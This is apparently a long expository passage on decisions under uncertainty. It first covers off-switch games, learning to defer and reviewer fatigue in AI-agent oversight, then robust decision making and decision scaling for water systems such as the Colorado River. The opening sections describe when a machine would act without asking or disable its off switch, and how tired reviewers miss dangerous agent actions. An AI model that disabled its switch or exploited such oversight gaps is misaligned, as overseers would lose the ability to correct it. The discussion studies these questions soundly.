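The agents in these theorems follow the mentor's advice because their designers built them to. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that tries to do what is best for a person would choose to let that person overrule it. The machine is considering an action worth U to the person, but is unsure of U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

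Suppose that, by the machine's estimate, the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the person knows the action's value and always chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 9 on average, because they allow the good action and stop the bad one. If the person chooses wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 6.2, still better than acting at once. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth only 3.4, so acting at once is better. The two options are equal at an error rate of about 36%.

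Now suppose the machine is 99% sure the action is good. It then estimates that acting is worth 9.4 and that waiting for the person who errs 20% of the time is worth 7.8, so it acts. If a shift has lowered the true chance to 90%, acting earns 4 on average, when waiting would have earned 6.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is perfectly rational, and strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the machine is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only with a perfectly rational person. When the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean m and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

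σ² × E[π′(U)] − |m| × P(correction).

π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is its slope, which is large when the person distinguishes well between good and bad actions. A correction is any decision that goes against the machine's best guess. Deferral therefore has value only while the machine is unsure and the person's choice is informative. Their example of an uninformative choice is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

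Designers could make a machine defer more by making it less sure of everything, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty lowers the value the machine produces, and lowers it faster when the machine has many options. They also note that the person is the machine's only source of information in the game. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself.

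Later papers relaxed the assumptions about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) showed that, even when the person's rationality is limited, a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

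The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a machine helps to delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the machine knows which system its code was written for. New code crashes the old system, while old code fails harmlessly on the new one. If the machine always asks, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75, so always asking is not the best policy here even when the person is perfectly rational.

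Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. Giving the person more, but not all, of this information sometimes makes it optimal for the machine to defer less. After conditions change, an operator who sees only the reservoir controller's recommendation is therefore in a much worse position than one who also sees the recent gauge readings.

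### Learning to defer

Engineers can also train a system to decide which cases to pass on. In learning to defer, a classifier makes predictions and a second component, the rejector, sends some cases to an expert. The best rule is to defer when

P(expert is right | case) ≥ P(classifier's most probable answer is right | case).

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced the standard training method, which treats "defer" as an additional answer that is rewarded in training whenever the expert got the case right. With enough data, this leads to the best rule for the conditions in which the data were collected.

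Both probabilities can go out of date. Suppose the classifier was right 90% of the time on a certain kind of scan in training and the radiologist 85%, so the system classifies those scans itself instead of asking the radiologist. If a new scanner cuts the classifier's accuracy to 70% but its confidence stays at 90%, the system will still classify them itself.

The human expert's accuracy can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper introduces a rejector, which decides when to defer to the expert, that takes into account the expert's recent record and position in the working session. It was tested on image classification with simulated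 experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy declined most sharply, the system's accuracy rose from 90.4% with a fixed rule to 93.7%. The gains for two other annotators were about 2 points and 1 point.

Most of this improvement came from handling declines the system had already seen in training. Hiding the expert's recent results from it lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. In tests with an added, unexpected drop in accuracy, the recent results improved performance by up to 0.58 points, so the method adapts only modestly to surprises. It also assumes that the task stays the same, so it doesn't cover the scanner example.

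The system learns how well the expert is doing only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the expert is tired, it can't find out that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that keeps learning while it operates. In one experiment, two simulated experts gradually swapped areas of expertise, and the system adjusted the share of cases it sent to each. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) proposes a method for data whose statistical properties change over time.

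### Limited human attention

Answering questions can tire the expert. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), each deferred case adds one to the person's workload, which changes the chance that the next answer is right. The downside of asking a question then includes any loss of accuracy in later answers.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied this idea to people who approve the actions of AI coding agents. In the simulation, the reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

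r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. Each later review lowers reliability by two percentage points, until the reviewer catches only a fifth of dangerous actions. If C is 25, reliability falls to 50% at the fiftieth review. In the opening example, asking breaks even at an error rate of 50%, so further questions in that session would do more harm than good.

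Turan used 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and varied the share that went to the reviewer. Sending everything was never the safest policy:

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

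The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real reviewers. The miss rates are high partly because the automatic guard that chose which actions to send for review was poor at judging these cases. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately. The most permissive called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the most cautious 45, so a controller may get different answers depending on which reviewer acts as its "mentor".

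Reviewer fatigue is a particular problem for agents that ask whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, because almost every situation may look unfamiliar after a shift. Suppose a clinic's program normally asks 20 questions a day, and new diagnosis codes raise this to 100. On Turan's curve with a C of 25, the reviewer's average reliability falls from 100% to 56%. An operator could prepare by setting a daily limit on questions and a fallback for cases beyond it.

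Even a fresh reviewer can't prevent harm that the controller didn't cause. In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) simulated a system that has a 2% chance at each of 20 steps of entering a bad regime it never leaves. In normal conditions, an aggressive policy earns 1.2 points a step and a cautious one earns 1. In the bad regime, both lose 2 points a step, and the aggressive policy also loses 10 points on entry. The aggressive policy averages 8.8 points in total and the cautious one 8.9, but the aggressive policy ends at −40 or worse in 7.8% of runs, compared with 2.0% for the cautious one.

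Duffey reports that human approval gates reduce such extreme losses but do not eliminate them, and that their effect depends on how late they detect the bad regime, how reliably they work and how severe the outcome is. He gives no figures for the gates, but his set-up allows a rough estimate. A gate that blocked the 10-point loss four times in five would cut the aggressive policy's rate of extreme losses from 7.8% to about 3.2%. A perfect gate would still leave 2%, because a system that enters the bad regime at the first step loses 40 points whichever policy it follows.

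### When nobody has a reason to step in

People can also intervene without being asked, but they may have little reason to if the controller seems to be doing well. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models a market in which every firm leaves its strategy to an AI agent. Each agent repeatedly chooses a business model from a huge catalogue, predicts the results and learns from what happens. It sees results only for the business models it tries.

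The market settles into what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and chooses what is best according to its beliefs. But its beliefs about untried business models may be wrong, and it has no reason to test them, so a better strategy can stay in the catalogue unused. The agent also would not ask for help under a rule based on its own prediction errors, because it makes hardly any.

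In the model, a manager can restart the search by adding a new idea to the catalogue, but may rationally decide not to. Suppose trying the idea would cut this year's profit to 60, with a 20% chance of finding a strategy that earns 130 a year from then on. A firm that now earns 100 would give up 40 this year for a 20% chance of gaining 30 a year, which is worth 300 at an interest rate of 10%. The expected gain is 60, so the trial is worthwhile. If the firm already earned 120, it would give up 60 for a 20% chance of gaining 10 a year, an expected gain of only 20, so it would keep its present strategy.

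The model has not been tested on real firms, and it assumes that people can think of business models the AI cannot, which may not stay true. It also assumes that the market's underlying probabilities stay fixed. If they changed, a firm that had used one profitable strategy for years would have little recent evidence about the alternatives, and its managers might know no better than the AI what to do next.

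## Planning studies: robust decision making

Water agencies often have to commit to a plan when nobody knows how likely each possible future is. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method for such choices, called robust decision making, at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and described it in a 2003 book. The method uses computer models to improve decisions without trying to improve predictions (Lempert 2025, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*).

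The idea grew out of an argument at RAND about war simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions. Bankes later argued that a model too uncertain for prediction can still be useful if analysts run it many times to see what follows from different assumptions.

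### The steps

1. The parties list their goals, the actions open to them and the conditions they are unsure of, and choose a simulator that connects the three.
2. Analysts run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of conditions.
3. They look for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a strategy meets its goals from those in which it fails.
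4. The parties compare what they would gain and lose with each strategy under those conditions.
5. They revise the strategies, often by adding actions that start only when a monitored quantity reaches a trigger, and go back to step 2.

The parties do not have to agree on probabilities first. People who expect different futures may still find that they prefer the same strategy.

An early application compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology, using a simulator with 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and from these they picked 1,611 that differed as much as possible. The resulting futures still differed by up to a factor of ten in their emissions in the middle of the 21st century. A policy combining taxes and subsidies performed well across these futures.

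### Scenario discovery

The third step is called scenario discovery. Analysts treat each future as a point on a graph with one axis for every uncertain condition, and mark the points at which the strategy fails. An algorithm then looks for a box, meaning a range for one or more of the conditions, that contains most of the failures and few successes. A common choice, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box around all the futures and trims thin slices off its sides, each time removing the slice that leaves the highest share of failures inside. Two numbers describe a box:

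coverage = failures in the box / all failures

density = failures in the box / all futures in the box

Suppose a reservoir's managers commit 80 units a year and will accept a shortfall in at most 20 years out of 100. They simulate 1,000 futures, spread evenly over mean inflows from 80 to 120 units and standard deviations from 10 to 30. The commitment fails in 421 of them. A box of all futures with a mean inflow below 95 contains 375 futures, of which 343 are failures. Its coverage is 343/421, or 81%, and its density is 343/375, or 91%. Widening the box to all mean inflows below 100 raises the coverage to 95% but lowers the density to 80%.

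No box can be perfect here, because the mean flow at which the commitment fails is lower for a steady river than for an erratic one. But the managers learn that the mean alone accounts for most of the failures, so they know to monitor it. A small fall in the mean may still take years to detect.

### Measures of robustness

Planners need to turn thousands of results into a score for each strategy. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compared eleven robustness measures and found that each is defined by three choices: what to record for each future (the result itself, the regret, or whether the strategy met its goal), which futures to count, and how to combine the recorded values.

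These choices can change the decision. Suppose again that the reservoir earns 1 for each unit it commits and loses 5 for each unit it fails to deliver. Every year brings exactly the mean inflow, which may be 100, 90, 80 or 70. The goal is to earn at least 80. Regret is how much less a commitment earns than the best possible one, which would match the inflow.

| Commitment | Payoff at 100 | Payoff at 90 | Payoff at 80 | Payoff at 70 | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Futures that meet the goal |
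|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 of 4 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 of 4 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 3 of 4 |

A planner who looks at the worst case would commit 70 units, one who minimises the largest regret would commit 75, and one who counts successful futures would commit 80.

McPhail and colleagues found that two measures usually rank a pair of options the same way if the measures are built alike and the same option does better in most of the futures they count. The measures are most likely to disagree when they are built differently and each option does better in some futures, as with the commitments of 75 and 80. This fitted the results of three case studies, which covered water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an invented river modelled on the Rhine. McPhail and colleagues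 suggest counting successful futures when there is a firm requirement, such as keeping a city supplied, and using regret when planners also worry about building too much. They also suggest giving more weight to bad futures when the consequences of failure are worse.

### Searching for strategies

Robust decision making needs a list of strategies to test, and a good list is hard to write when the parties have several conflicting goals. In 2013 Kasprzyk and colleagues added an automatic search for strategies, creating many-objective robust decision making. An evolutionary algorithm generates strategies, keeps the better ones and varies them. It ends with a set in which no strategy beats another on one goal without doing worse on some other. Analysts then test the whole set across many futures.

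The search uses only one reference future, so it may produce strategies that do badly in all the others. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares this search with two variants. Multi-scenario search repeats the search in several futures where the first strategies failed. Robust optimisation scores every candidate strategy over a set of futures during the search.

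Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested the methods on a simulated town that decides how much pollution to release into a lake. Too much pollution will permanently spoil the lake. A strategy could be a fixed schedule, a rule applied every ten years, or a rule applied every year, which is in effect a controller. The more the search took robustness into account, the more robust the strategies proved in later tests, but the worse they did in individual reference futures. Adaptive rules improved robustness without reducing this loss. Bartholomew and Kwakkel consider multi-scenario search a practical compromise, since robust optimisation gives up more performance in the reference futures. The lake problem is simplified, so the balance could be different for a real water system.

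### The Colorado River Basin Study

One of the most extensive applications of robust decision making is to the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) between four upstream and three downstream US states, and a 1944 treaty allots another 1.5 million to Mexico. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the river's natural flow averaged 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024, but only 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. Two large reservoirs, Lake Powell and, further downstream, Lake Mead, help to cover the gap between the allotments and the flow as long as they have enough water stored.

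Between 2010 and 2012 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, and the seven states studied how the system would cope until 2060. Working with RAND, they took 1,959 sequences of river flow from gauge records, reconstructions of past climate and climate models. They combined these with six projections of demand and two assumptions about reservoir operation to make 23,508 futures. A simulator called CRSS then calculated monthly flows and lake levels. The two main goals were for the upstream states to let through an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over every ten years, and for Lake Mead to stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

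Under the existing rules, the system missed these goals in many futures. Scenario discovery showed that Lake Mead was in danger if flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Both conditions had occurred in the historical record. In the climate projections, all of them at least 2°F warmer, the lake was in danger unless rainfall and snowfall were at least 5% above the historical average. The system missed the upstream states' goal when flow kept declining, which happened only in the climate projections.

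The participants then put together four portfolios of actions, such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation on farms and in cities. One portfolio favoured reliable supply and another the environment. A third included every action from those two, and the fourth only the actions they shared. Once a year in the simulations, a manager checked the levels of both lakes and the last five years of flow. When these fell below set triggers, the manager started the next most cost-effective action in the portfolio. In futures with declining flow, the reliability and all-inclusive portfolios left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years and cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 to $5.25 billion a year.

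In a 2015 follow-up study, Evan Bloom varied the triggers. Acting earlier prevented more failures but could cost more. Carrying on as before led to high regret in dry futures, and taking every action at once led to high regret in wet ones. Strategies with triggers avoided both extremes, but they still led to too little construction in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, partly because recent flows do not predict later ones well.

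Bloom also simulated how a planner's beliefs would change. In 2012 the planner assigns a probability of 50% to a decline in flow, 25% to a severe decline and 25% to everything else. In one future, the flow drops until its long-term average is about 12 million acre-feet. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the futures without a decline, but is still not sure that the decline is severe. This delay matters because in many of the driest futures, none of the portfolios was enough.

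The river has since had a worse drought than the one that scenario discovery identified. Its flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2021, and in the summer of 2026 both lakes fell to record lows, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). Planners already knew that a long drought empties reservoirs, but they learned from the study's 23,508 futures roughly how dry and how long a dangerous drought would be. The states later developed some of the low-regret actions, but these did not stop the decline.

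### The rules for 2027 onwards

The government's 2007 operating rules expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) compares possible replacements across 400 futures, using methods developed from the 2012 study. The agency explains that its earlier forecasts, which used probabilities, had not conveyed the real risks and had contributed to inadequate protection against the drought.

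The table gives the share of futures in which each lake stays above a chosen level in every month from 2027 to 2039. Both levels leave a margin above the point where the dam can no longer generate power. The cuts are the largest planned yearly reductions in deliveries to the downstream states and Mexico.

| Plan | Largest cut (million acre-feet) | Lake Powell always above 3,500 feet | Lake Mead always above 975 feet |
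|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 69% or 81%, depending on how users share the cuts |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% |
| Preferred plan, as simulated | 3.6 | 58% | 72% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% |

Here too, the choice of measure affects which policy looks more robust. The Bureau of Reclamation also estimated how low the average flow from 2027 to 2036 would have to be for Lake Powell to drop below 3,500 feet at least once. The figure is 12.5 million acre-feet for Supply Driven and 11.9 million for Basic Coordination, which makes Basic Coordination look more robust. By the share of futures, Basic Coordination is less robust, at 19% against 35% for Supply Driven. The two measures cover different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement.

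The preferred plan's critical flow is 10.1 million acre-feet, about 15% below the driest ten years on record. If flows average less than 10 million acre-feet, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in 49% to 59% of months even under the three plans with the largest cuts.

The preferred plan is a ten-year framework instead of a fixed set of rules. The government will normally issue guidelines for two years at a time, within limits such as releasing 5 to 12 million acre-feet from Lake Powell each year. If officials project that Lake Powell will fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, they must consult on further action rather than carry out a response that engineers have already tested. The simulated results are for only one of the many sets of guidelines that the framework allows.

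The government adopted the framework on 21 August 2026, together with guidelines for 2027 and 2028 (Bureau of Reclamation, *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*). Nevada sued within days. Its yearly allocation of 300,000 acre-feet could shrink by up to 213,556 (Heath, 2026, *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*). Arizona joined the suit in October, and its largest supplier of river water asked to join soon afterwards. That supplier was also still working on an agreement with California and Nevada to cover the period through 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*). In November the federal government asked for more time to respond to Arizona's challenge. Another suit, reported on 3 December, alleges that the government broke environmental law and endangered a threatened fish (Heath,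 2026, *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules*).

Lempert considers consensus-building one of the purposes of robust decision making. But the seven Colorado River states did not reach a long-term agreement in four years of talks, even though the agency had given them an online tool for designing and comparing strategies. Simulations can show how much water use must fall in a dry decade, but they can't determine which users should cut back.

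### Objections and replies

A simulator can reveal only the failures that its designers made possible. A reservoir model that leaves out orchards cannot show orchards dying. Defenders answer that they use models to trace the consequences of assumptions, which takes less accuracy than prediction. They add that the parties can include a missing factor in the next round. That works if someone suspects the factor matters, but a mistake that nobody suspects affects every run, and the large number of runs may then give false confidence.

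The results also depend on the ranges that analysts sample. In the reservoir example, the commitment of 80 units failed in 42% of futures when the mean ran from 80 to 120, but it fails in 67% if the mean runs from 70 to 110. In the Colorado study, the Bureau of Reclamation took one collection of 5,600 flow sequences, removed 996 as implausibly wet, and had an algorithm pick 150 that differed as much as possible from one another and from those the Bureau already had. Choosing sequences this way is good for finding a plan's weaknesses, but it means that the share of futures in which the plan succeeds is not an estimate of how often it would succeed.

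Critics add that counting futures implicitly assigns them probabilities. McPhail and colleagues note that measures based on an average in effect give every future the same weight, as if all were equally probable. Slides on the Colorado from CWEMF (2024), a forum for water modellers in California, describe sampling futures "without assigning likelihood beforehand". Yet the Bureau of Reclamation says in its 2026 study that a higher percentage means a lake is "more likely" to stay above the critical level. It also calls failure of the preferred plan reasonably unlikely over the next ten years because no past decade was dry enough to cause it. This argument relies on past frequencies, but the agency itself estimates that 2017 to 2026 will be the driest decade on record, at about 11.5 million acre-feet a year.

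Analysts can respond by reporting results separately for different conditions, so that readers can apply their own probabilities. The agency also did this, sorting futures into classes that ranged from recent flows to critically dry ones. The boundary between success and failure also depends less on which futures are sampled than the number of failures does. With a standard deviation of 20, the reservoir's commitment of 80 fails whenever the mean is below about 97, however many such futures the analysts include.

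Another reply is to introduce probabilities openly at the end, by asking how probable the bad conditions would have to be to change the decision. Bloom estimated that if the chance of a severe decline in the Colorado's flow is about 30%, the actions in the 2012 study will probably not be enough, and the region will need larger changes, such as water markets or new pricing. In the earlier example of expected regret, wrongly keeping the reservoir's old commitment had four times the regret of wrongly cutting it, so cutting is better whenever the probability of a fall in inflows is above 20%. Parties can agree to cut without settling the probability if all their estimates are above 20%, as when they range from 30% to 60%, but not if the estimates fall on both sides of 20%, as when they range from 10% to 40%.

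## Planning studies: decision scaling

Studies of climate change and water supply usually begin with projections from global climate models. Analysts adjust the projections to the scale of a river basin, use them to simulate river flows, and use the flows to simulate the reservoirs. Planners then learn how the system would perform only in the futures the climate models produced. *Decision scaling* (Brown, Ghile and colleagues, 2012) reversed this order. Planners first find the climates in which a system fails, much as in scenario discovery, and then consult projections. They need only judge whether the climates that call for action are more or less probable than those that don't, without having to predict the future climate.

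### The three steps

1. The planners and the people who depend on the system choose a measure of performance and the lowest value they will accept. Analysts build a model that calculates this measure from the climate.
2. The analysts run the model through a wide range of climates, including improbable ones, and separate those in which the system performs acceptably from those in which it doesn't. This step is now usually called a climate stress test.
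3. They use projections, and any other evidence about the future climate, to estimate the probability of each group.

In the second step, the analysts look for a climate response function, a formula that links performance directly to a few climate statistics:

Y = g(v).

Here v might be the average temperature and precipitation over 30 years or more, and Y might be the system's performance over the same period. The formula replaces the whole chain of models, so analysts can evaluate hundreds of projections with little computing.

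We already know that the reservoir that commits 80 units a year exceeds the limit of 20 shortfalls in 100 years when its mean inflow is below about 97. Suppose that each extra 1% of precipitation adds 2 units to the mean inflow and each degree of warming removes 4. Two degrees of warming with no change in precipitation would then lower the mean from 100 to 92, causing shortfalls in 27 years out of 100. Four degrees of warming with 8% more precipitation would leave the mean at 100, so the commitment would stay within the limit.

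The threshold also simplifies the choice between decisions. In standard decision theory, a planner picks the decision d with the smallest expected loss,

Σ L(d, θᵢ) × P(θᵢ),

where θᵢ is a possible climate and L the loss that d would bring in it. Brown and colleagues replace L with 1 if performance is unacceptable and 0 if it is acceptable. The expected loss from doing nothing is then just the probability of the climates in which the system fails. This keeps the probability in plain view, but it hides how bad a failure is. The reservoir's commitment would fall short in 21 years out of 100 at a mean of 96 and in 69 at a mean of 70, and both count as a loss of 1. Planners who care about the difference can use a continuous loss instead.

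### Why projections come last

Climate projections are a poor tool for finding failures. A study may have a few dozen of them, while a stress test can cover thousands of climates. Ray and Brown (2015), in *Confronting Climate Uncertainty in Water Resources Planning and Project Design*, add that climate models do worst at local floods, droughts and year-to-year variability, which matter most to a water system. The models also don't show the full range of what could happen. The spread of projections widened from one generation of models to the next, so the earlier spread was too narrow, and the later one may be too. A study that starts from projections also goes out of date whenever a new set appears, while the results of a stress test change only if the system does.

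Projections do contain information about how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, which a purely statistical simulation lacks. The difficulty is to turn them into probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

P(climate | projection) ∝ P(projection | climate) × P(climate).

The first factor on the right describes the climate models' skill, meaning how often they would project a dry future if one was coming. Weather forecasters can estimate their skill from thousands of past forecasts, but the coming century will happen only once. Brown and colleagues therefore give every model run the same weight and call the result a subjective probability. They use it to rank the dangers the stress test found, not to forecast how often those dangers will occur.

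A rough weight can be enough for a decision. Suppose 7 of 20 runs put the reservoir's mean inflow below 97, a weight of 35%. In the earlier example of regret, cutting the commitment was better whenever the probability of such low inflow was above 20%. To keep the commitment, the managers would have to believe that 35% is nearly double the true probability.

### The Boston example

Brown and colleagues illustrated the method with a simplified version of the two reservoirs that supply Boston. They set the acceptable reliability, meaning the probability of delivering all the water demanded, at 95%. They then generated 50,000 years of artificial net inflow (inflow minus evaporation) and divided the series into 1,000 segments of 50 years. The same random process produced every segment, but some were wetter than others by chance, so the researchers could see which features of a segment affected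 the system's reliability. They compared monthly averages, the correlation between successive years and several other statistics. Mean yearly net inflow alone explained 98% of the variance in reliability. Reservoirs that carry water over from year to year even out most of the variation within a year.

This made it reasonable to look for a response function based on average climate. The researchers used published regressions to link temperature and precipitation to inflow, and inflow to reliability. Reliability hardly changed across most of the climates they tried. It dropped quickly where temperatures rose a lot and precipitation rose only a little, because warming makes more water evaporate from soil and plants before it reaches the reservoirs.

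The researchers brought in climate projections only at this point, using 39 of them and dividing each into four periods between 2000 and 2100. In every period, the probability that reliability would fall below 95% was under 15%, which with equal weights means at most five of the 39 runs. The researchers concluded that the projections gave no reason for immediate action. However, one run fell far below the threshold, and they advised planners to monitor whether the climate moved in that direction and to prepare for droughts lasting several years.

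The runs that came close to the threshold or crossed it combined fairly strong warming with little extra precipitation. The runs with the most warming did not fail. Planners often pick the most extreme projections to cover the range of possible futures, and here that practice could have missed the dangerous ones.

Brown and colleagues call the case illustrative and warn against treating the result as an estimate of the real system's reliability. They assumed a demand of 300 million gallons a day, the most the system can safely supply and well above what Boston was using. They chose the 95% threshold arbitrarily, ignored extra evaporation from the reservoirs' surface, and kept the variability and clustering of dry years unchanged from the past. Their artificial inflows also had only a short memory, unlike the flow of the Nile.

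The example also did not show whether the method would work on a large system with several goals. Turner, Marlow and colleagues (2014), in *Linking climate projections to performance*, applied it to Melbourne's supply network, using 1,000 artificial streamflow records and 138 projections. They based the threshold on how much water the network could supply while meeting several performance criteria, and found it easy to include uncertainty about future demand.

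### Colorado Springs

The water utility of Colorado Springs, which serves about 458,000 people, worked with researchers from the University of Massachusetts and the National Center for Atmospheric Research to apply decision scaling to its long-term planning. About 70% of the city's water comes from the Colorado River basin, on the other side of the continental divide. They tested 50 combinations of average temperature and precipitation. Because precipitation in the region varies over decades, they simulated each combination seven times, with different sequences of wet and dry years. They considered performance unacceptable if the system failed to meet indoor demand at any point in 59 simulated years.

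With the city's 2016 demand, the system coped with moderate warming and drying but failed when warming exceeded about 2.2°C and precipitation also fell. With the demand the utility expects by about 2050, it failed even in the present climate. The city's growth was therefore a more certain threat to its supply than climate change, a result that a study varying only the climate would not have shown.

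For the third step, the analysts estimated the probability of a climate in which the system fails in two ways. The first treated every climate model as independent and gave a probability of essentially zero at the 2016 demand. The second accounted for similarities between models, because research groups often borrow large parts of one another's models, and 30 models may therefore provide far fewer than 30 independent estimates. This widened the range of likely climates and raised the probability of failure to 0.7%, about the yearly chance of a 100-year flood. The analysts considered that high enough to justify investment, since failure would mean taps running dry. They did not have to repeat the stress test, because the second method changed only the probability of failure and not the set of climates in which the system fails.

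### The World Bank's decision tree

A lender that finances water projects around the world cannot afford a full stress test for each one. Ray and Brown estimate that decision scaling takes a couple of months and less than $100,000 if the necessary models exist, and up to two years and $200,000 if they don't. They designed a four-phase decision tree for the World Bank that matches the depth of the analysis to the risk.

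| Phase | Work | A project leaves the tree if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | The project manager fills in a two-page worksheet | climate has no measurable effect on it, as with most training programmes |
| 2. Initial analysis | Analysts use a simple model to compare climate with other risks, such as population growth | the other risks are much larger |
| 3. Stress test | Specialists run a detailed model through a wide range of climates | it has no serious weakness in any climate that might reasonably occur |
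| 4. Risk management | Planners change the design and test it again, or turn to a method such as robust decision making | a new design passes, or the planners abandon the project |

The assessment of a set of hydropower plants on the Sanaga River in Cameroon ended in the second phase of the decision tree. A 10% drop in the river's flow would reduce the energy from four plants by only 3% to 5%. In the worst case, climate change would lower the economic return on two of the dam projects from 14.5% to 13%, which the sponsor would still find attractive.

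In the third phase of a different hydropower project, the stress test defined failure by regret, here the extra cost of electricity from the proposed design, with a limit of $500 per gigawatt-hour. Of 121 projections, 22 fell among the climates in which the design exceeded the limit. This count does not show how severe the failures would be, so Ray and Brown also rate each danger by its impact and the evidence for it. A danger ranks highest if its impact is large, many projections point to it and similar conditions appear in the historical record. The project went on to the fourth and last phase, which borrows from other methods because decision scaling has no explicit procedure for choosing a remedy.

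The early exits save money at some risk. In the second phase, analysts judge a project's sensitivity over the range of climates that the models project, although Ray and Brown themselves argue that this range is too narrow. A project may therefore leave the tree because the projections show little change, before analysts have stress-tested it against climates outside that range.

### Floods whose probabilities change

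Averages over 30 or 50 years work well for large reservoirs, but a levee can fail in a single day. *Nonstationary decision model for flood risk decision scaling* (Spence and Brown, 2016) adapts decision scaling to floods by letting the probability distribution of each year's highest flow change over time. A levee with a 1% chance of overflowing every year has about a 40% chance of overflowing at least once in 50 years, but that rises to about 64% if the yearly chance increases steadily from 1% to 3% over the same period.

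Because such a trend is hard to estimate from a flood record, Spence and Brown vary it as another condition in the stress test. They move it in steps across its plausible range, along with the value people place on a river's natural flow. For each combination, a computer search finds the flood-management strategy with the lowest expected cost. The analysts then choose one of these strategies that is the best or close to the best in as many combinations as possible. They can instead count only the combinations that estimates of future floods suggest are most likely.

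In a simplified example based on Iowa City, where recent floods had been larger than any on record, the analysis favoured a mixture of construction and other measures. It also showed that strategies that keep options open do not necessarily have low regret, because an option, such as land held in reserve for a higher levee, costs money even if nobody ever uses it. This qualifies Brown's 2010 advice to keep rarely needed measures in reserve.

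*Methods for incorporating ecological impacts with climate uncertainty*, a 2017 dissertation that also studies the Iowa River, develops two tools. One is a trend test whose threshold depends on the expected cost of a wrong conclusion instead of a fixed false-alarm rate. The other uses projections to set starting probabilities and the historical record to update them. Planners can then revise their weights as new measurements arrive, without repeating the stress test.

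### Limits of the method

Some systems have no usable response function. Brown and colleagues give the example of sudden floods in small basins, which depend more on local weather than on average climate. They rightly note that analysts at least discover the problem before spending effort on projections. Their claim that no other method of climate analysis is likely to do much better in such a case is weaker, because a poor fit may only mean that the analysts chose the wrong statistics. For example, the heaviest hour of rain in a small basin can change with the climate even if the 30-year average does not.

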